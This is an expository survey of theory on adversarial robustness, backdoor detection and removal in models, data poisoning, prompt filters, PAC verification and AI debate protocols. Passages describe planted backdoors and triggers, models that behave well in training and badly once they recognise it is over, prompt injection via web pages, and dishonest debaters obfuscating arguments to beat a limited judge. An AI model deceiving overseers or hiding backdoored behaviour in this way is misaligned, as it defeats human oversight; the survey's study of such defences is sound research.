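An adversary who can shift each input number by r can lower the score by r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When the weights come from a single noisy example, their average absolute value is 4.1, so an adversary with r = 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000, which turns almost every correct answer into a wrong one. The errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can make them add up. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1, and the adversary can then lower the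 score by only about 5,800. In general, this method needs about r²σ² examples, which grows as r²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learner needs at least about r²√d/log d examples, however much computation it has. Their proof uses the best estimate of each θ_i after n examples, which has a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). If all these estimates are smaller than r, an adversary can cancel everything the learner has inferred from the data about the difference between the classes, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

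The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the kind of data, though. If every input number is 1 or −1 and r is below 1, rounding removes any perturbation, and one example is again enough in a similar task. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a robust network needed. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, where a network trained for robustness fitted the perturbed training images but had a robust accuracy of only 47% on test images. The extra examples may not need labels, because a learner can check whether a prediction stays the same under small changes without knowing if it is correct. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) improved robustness on both datasets this way.

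### No extra examples in the worst case

The Gaussian task is unusually easy for an ordinary learner. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that when a learner must succeed on every distribution, robustness requires no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. In both cases the number of examples grows in proportion to the VC dimension. This is compatible with the Gaussian result because linear rules on d numbers have a VC dimension of about d, so the worst-case bound already allows about d examples, well above the √d that the Gaussian task requires.

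The proof uses a learner that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote, whereas practitioners usually train a single network on perturbed examples (adversarial training). For some classes of rules, any method that outputs a single rule from the class fails, no matter how much data it has. Voting helps because an adversary may be able to fool each classifier separately, but must find one input that fools at least half of them.

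The vote can require many training runs. Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that some classes of VC dimension 10 require at least 2,047 robust training runs, and that extra data cannot reduce this number. The bound applies to learners that can use the class only through such runs. For linear rules, the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to d.

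### Parameters: the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the steepest slope of a network's output, known as its Lipschitz constant L. If the output is 1 at some input, it can't change sign within a distance of 1/L. They considered n examples with d numbers each, scaled to a length of about 1, and labels that are partly random. If a network with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability

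L ≥ about √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the noise. About n parameters are enough to memorise n labels, but a fit with a slope of around 1 takes about nd.

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional data called isoperimetry. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, for example, a function with slope L is close to its average value almost everywhere. It differs from that average by a sizeable amount with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²). Suppose the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1. The average can't be close to both values, so a function that fits the labels must be far from its average on about half of the n inputs. For a function chosen in advance, this happens with probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

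e^(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law. The argument counts candidates, as the one for the sample complexity of a finite class did, but here smoothness makes each candidate far less likely to fit the data.

The law is close to the best possible. A model can store all n training inputs with their labels and place a smooth bump around each input. Such a model needs n(d + 1) numbers and has a slope of around 1.

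### What counts as the dimension of an image

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Taken literally, the law implies a slope of at least 28 for a network with 60,000 parameters, and at least about 7 for one with a million. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an nd between 0.9 and 9 million. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law's estimate is closer to these parameter counts than the classical rule of one parameter per example, though Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

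They also suggested that robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. This assumes an effective dimension of around 2,000. They cite a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters. Robustly trained networks had already reached that size by 2021. Until someone can measure the right dimension, the law is a poor guide to how large a robust network must be.

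The law also gives only a necessary condition for robustness. Some random-feature models stay fragile at any size, and the law does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law up to a logarithmic factor for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, whereas three-layer networks with huge weights can violate it. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with more extreme values than a Gaussian produces. For such data, the full bound holds only if the number of parameters is not much larger than the number of examples. Beyond that point, the result guarantees only that a smooth fit takes about n√d parameters instead of nd.

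### Computation: a robust classifier that is hard to find

A learner with enough examples and parameters still has to find the robust classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task in which finding it is the only obstacle to robustness.

The construction starts with two distributions on a line. Both match a standard Gaussian in their mean, variance and many higher moments, but they concentrate around different points, with gaps between them. The first class follows one distribution along several hidden directions in d-dimensional space, the second class follows the other, and the remaining directions contain only Gaussian noise. The gaps let anyone who knows the hidden directions tell the classes apart, even after small perturbations. Exhaustive search can find a robust classifier from about d examples. A statistical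 query algorithm, which receives only approximate averages, gets almost the same answers for both classes unless its queries align with the hidden directions. It therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers have only exponentially small error.

So far, ordinary learning is just as hard. The last step adds one more input number, which is 0 for the first class and a tiny value ρ for the second. A simple rule can now classify every input from that number alone. But an adversary who can change the input by slightly more than ρ can erase this difference, and a robust learner then has to solve the original hard problem.

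The task is very artificial because it combines a puzzle designed to be hard for statistical query algorithms with a fragile clue to the answer. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether natural data can be hard in this way. They also believe that no fast algorithm of any kind solves their task, partly because the only exceptions then known to such statistical query bounds involved linear equations, as with parity. Lattice algorithms that solve some noiseless single-index problems are a later exception, but this task includes noise. Real images may well contain fragile clues like the extra number, but there is no evidence that the sturdier clues in them are computationally hard to find.

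### How robustness grows with scale

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how data, parameters and computation affect robustness on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training on networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a Chinchilla-style formula with an added term for image quality. Guided by this formula, they trained a network on 500 million images. It reached 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

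The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level takes about 10³⁰ operations. That is 1.7 million times Chinchilla's training budget, even though the dataset contains only tiny pictures. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the largest runs, which used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. With the help of GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. If people got all the other test images right, human accuracy would also be about 90%. Without the 727 images, the network still scores only 79.5%, compared with about 96% for people.

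Larger models are more robust to milder disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the failure rate of vision models by about 13 percentage points. But the tests mostly used random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much easier to withstand than worst-case changes.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers one explanation for why scaling has helped so little. It estimates the dimension of the region of images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence, meaning the number of independent ways an image can vary within that region. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. The network therefore classifies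 as cats a vast number of images that look like noise to people, and some of these lie close to any given picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks had regions of much higher dimension than natural images. The lower dimension may not cause the robustness, since robust training could reduce the dimension as a side effect.

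### Spending computation on each input

Extra computation when a model runs may improve robustness with fewer resources than other methods. For each input, *TAME* (2026) adjusts the prompts of a model that links images and text. A single adjustment raised average robust accuracy by 15 to 26 percentage points and took less than 0.2 seconds. Such gains need repeated testing, because many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them.

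For language models, the perturbation is usually text that an attacker adds to the input, and no simple distance limits it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without any adversarial training for the tasks. On many tasks with one clearly correct response, such as solving an arithmetic problem or ignoring instructions planted on a web page, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. By contrast, earlier work had found that larger models without adversarial training were only modestly and unreliably more robust.

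More reasoning helped less when the rules were unclear. Attackers requesting harmful information often found wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the policy, and reasoning can't settle a question that the policy leaves open. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can't repair a law by applying it more carefully.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and proposed that it helps most when the attacked inputs resemble the training data. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, as long as the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Developers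 therefore have a security reason to hide chains of thought from users, even if they keep them readable for their own monitors.

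## Checking a model with less computation than it has

An attacker who can only choose inputs has to exploit weaknesses a model already has, but whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular input, called the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector. The detector is 90% accurate on random tax returns, but its developer can get any return approved by writing the address slightly differently. The buyer usually has less data and computing power than the developer, so checking the model has to take less of both than training it.

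### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor detection as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from some class, such as all networks with a given architecture. A random draw from D then determines the trigger x*. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function f* from the same class that must differ from f on x* but on at most a share ε of inputs overall. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input from D or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's complete description, including any weights. A class is defendable if some strategy wins with probability close to 1 against every attacker.

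The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on another random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

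### What the defender can do with unlimited time

Without a time limit, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best winning probability is 1 − Θ(dε), or 1/2 if that is higher.

The defender tries to predict what the clean function would output on the suspicious input. The defender first uses the received function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that usually none of them is among the altered ones. An optimal learning rule then uses this sample to predict the suspicious input's label. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote to make the prediction reliable. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games.

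At ε = 1/d, every defence fails completely, including this one. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives them random labels, and flips the label of the one that is the trigger. The other labels contain no information about the flipped one.

### Defence can be easier than learning

The optimal learning rule takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable when ε is small enough.

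The reverse is false, because a class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of 2^n functions on n-bit inputs, each with random labels. No efficient learner can predict such a function on inputs it has not seen. But any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and the defender wins by default. The proof gives every program access to a shared table of random bits, because the functions would otherwise be too large to write down. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table.

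Defence also takes less computation than learning for decision trees, which are a more natural case. A decision tree tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. With uniformly random inputs, a leaf at depth t is reached with probability 2^(−t), so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs end at depth 20 or more. Suppose the trigger ends at depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees give different answers on the trigger, and also on every input that matches it on all the bits tested along the two paths, so they disagree on at least a 2^(−(a+b)) share of inputs. If ε is below 2^(−40), a + b must exceed 40. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 20, which puts b above 20. The defender only has to reject inputs that end at depth 20 or more, which takes one run of the tree and no examples.

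Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it is based on how the function computes its answer. Mechanistic defences are harder to find for other classes. In one of their examples, f* differs from a very simple formula on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate in f* receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so monitoring for rarely used parts would reveal nothing unusual.

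### Why general circuits cannot be defended

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no polynomial-time defender does appreciably better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the output on only one input. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They can be used to build pseudorandom functions, whose output on one input cannot be efficiently predicted from their outputs on others, so a defence based on learning fails. The proof also assumes that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits, rewriting them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two circuits with the same behaviour. A defender who reads the rewritten circuit then cannot efficiently tell whether it treats one input as an exception. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

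Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this. A defender with the secret key used to build it would also win easily, so information about how a model was made can be more useful than the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in models that behave well during training and badly once they recognise that training is over. A developer who suspects this can search the whole training record. But the trigger need not be random in that case, and a defence that learns a second model by a similar process may reproduce the problem.

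Two related theorems limit other checks that use little computation. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that no efficient inspection can detect certain planted backdoors, unless the inspector can break standard post-quantum encryption. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Neither theorem shows that its result holds for a typical model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may be contrived.

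### What the lattice results of November 2026 change

Much post-quantum encryption relies on lattice problems, as does Qian's theorem that some small ReLU networks are impossible to learn quickly. Anthropic published four papers about such problems on 30 November 2026. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

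The attack works on certain structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. For a fixed number of components, each of degree n, it takes n^(O(log n)) operations on a quantum computer. In the current standards, n is 256. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations for the smallest standard parameters. This is much more than 256^(log₂ 256), or 2⁶⁴, because the O notation omits a large constant factor in the exponent. The two standards that the panel examined also reach higher security levels by adding components rather than raising n. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises organisations that use these standards to do nothing for now.

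The theorems about learning and checking are asymptotic, so the attack could affect them even though it doesn't break deployed encryption. A theorem that assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these structured problems is unaffected, because n^(log n) grows faster than every polynomial. If a theorem assumes that a quantum computer needs something like 2^(√n) steps, its premise is now false. Theorems based on unstructured lattices are better supported than before. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by conventional computers on mainstream systems of either type. Other researchers have used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices with conventional computers, but those attacks are only slightly faster than exponential. The original time-lock puzzle construction relies on repeated squaring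 modulo an RSA number, not on lattices.

### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who sets a model's weights directly can build cryptography into them. Many backdoors in the research literature come from poisoning instead, where the attacker only adds examples with chosen labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such backdoors cannot have cryptographic protection. If training on poisoned examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, that training is itself an efficient way to learn the rule, so poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient learner can find. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training to learn the rule.

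Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a lattice problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which the defender can't get just by having access to the weights. In practice, defenders get them from red-teaming or from investigating an attack after it happens. An existing method for inferring triggers from a model provided good enough labels for moderately complex rules, but the defender needed more labels as the rules became more complex.

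### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues looked for a way to remove faults from a model whether or not they can be detected, starting from an old idea about correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results, which cancels the u. Each of the three calls fails 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

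For a model that should follow a linear rule with n input numbers, the method picks two points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input and are each uniformly random on their own. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably accurate at both points, and extending the line through its two answers gives a prediction for the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking the median removes outliers. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples.

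Whether a check works depends on which inputs it uses. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, averages the model's outputs on inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker who controls the model can make its outputs wrong throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering overall accuracy.

But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 1,000 input numbers, the model must be accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version magnifies errors less and prevents an attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down.

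Goldwasser and colleagues also clean entire models when a limited number of parities account for the true labels. Parities are much easier to find here than from random examples, because the defender can query the model on any input. If the model computes a parity exactly, flipping one bit at a time shows which bits belong to the secret set. If it makes some errors, the defender can use the older Goldreich–Levin algorithm. The defender can find every important parity in an accurate model this way, then estimate each one's weight from trusted data. The resulting model is practically independent of anything the attacker did.

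In this setting, the attacker can choose the suspicious input, which the defendability game does not allow. But the true labels must have a known simple form, such as a linear rule, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and nobody knows such a form for the correct answers to ordinary language tasks. Buyers can check a model's accuracy with a modest random sample. The paper contains no experiments.

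### Verifying a model with fewer examples than learning takes

A buyer may also want to know whether a model is as good as the developer claims. If a perfect rule exists and the model makes no mistakes on about 460 fresh examples, the buyer can be 99% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Learning a class with VC dimension 1,000 to that standard takes at least 960 examples. With noisy labels, the buyer can still measure accuracy easily, but a score of 70% might be the best possible, or the developer might have held back a better model.

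A buyer can sometimes rule this out when the models are parities, because the squares of the label's correlations with all parities add up to at most 1, as in the lower bound for sparse parity. Suppose a developer names a set S whose parity agrees with 90% of the labels, a correlation of 0.8. The square of 0.8 is 0.64, so no other parity can have a correlation above √0.36 = 0.6, or agree with more than 80% of the labels. The buyer can then confirm that S gives the best parity with about 500 random examples, however hard S was to find. But if S agrees with only 60% of the labels, another parity could agree with almost 99%.

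Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) handle such cases by letting the buyer question the developer, in a framework called PAC verification. For functions made up of a few parities, the buyer needs only random examples, while the developer needs the labels of specially chosen inputs. For one class they constructed, the number of examples the buyer needs is only about the square root of the number needed for learning. For another, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. None of these classes resembles the networks people use.

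### Debate before a limited judge

Average accuracy is little help in judging a single complicated answer, such as a large change to a program. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to debate such answers in front of a human judge. Debate is related to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks a far more powerful prover by asking it questions.

Suppose model A outputs a result for a computation with a million steps. A also outputs the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point, and model B marks one half as containing a mistake. They repeat this on the marked half, and after 20 rounds a single step remains, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe these include many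 problems that are far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

But perfect play can require unlimited computation, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and A claims that x is prime. A splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Fast tests can show that x is not prime without finding a factor, so both debaters know that one of the claims is false. But to win, B has to choose the right range in every round, which amounts to factoring x. The chance of guessing correctly for ten rounds is one in ten billion. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

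Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided this problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which drops the repeated splitting. A has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, B points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater can then win without using far more computation than the opponent. But A has to spell everything out, which for a large code change means writing documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

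### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the repeated splitting but no longer requires B to find the flaw. A, the prover, answers the question and splits the argument into q subclaims. B, the estimator, gives a probability for each. A then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether B's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The protocol compares this probability with the one implied by B's estimates for the next round's subclaims. A gains if B's probability was off in the direction A named and loses if it was off in the opposite direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces B's estimates. The stakes grow each round, so exposing an error late outweighs earlier losses.

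In the prime number example, B can reply that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. A cannot factor x either, so A will probably pick a range without a factor, where B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If A obfuscates again, B's estimate is off by one point in the next round, so A gains almost nothing by lying.

The main theorem has a guarantee for each side. With d rounds of splitting and a stability parameter ρ, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computation B has. Conversely, for every prover there is an estimator, built from a limited number of calls to the prover, that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

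(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. The prover can earn the full reward only by answering almost every question correctly.

An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the answer, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, because an error in any step breaks it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it safe but less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean. Their definition of stability has changed because the main theorem in the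 first preprint contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### What the debate theorem requires of real models

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable estimator exists. Its proof builds one using a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. Ordinary training might not find an equally good estimator.

The guaranteed size is also very large. Suppose each claim depends on a majority of five subclaims, all of them true, and the debate has five levels, so there are only 3,125 claims at the bottom. Then ρ = 2 is enough. For a guarantee that the prover is right at least 90% of the time, the formula allows the estimator about 40 trillion operations, times the input length and an unknown constant. Checking all 3,125 claims would take far less computation. The theorem offers a saving only for much deeper debates with very stable arguments,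 although a trained estimator might need far fewer operations than the formula allows.

The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question. It also assumes that human judgement is correct in the last round. If people share a systematic error, training will reward models for repeating it.

Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Model judges chose correctly 76% and 48% of the time. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found that debate helped weaker model judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked. When the judges and debaters had the same information, debate did not reliably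 beat letting the judge answer alone. This second case is closer to the theorems, in which the judge has the facts but limited computation.
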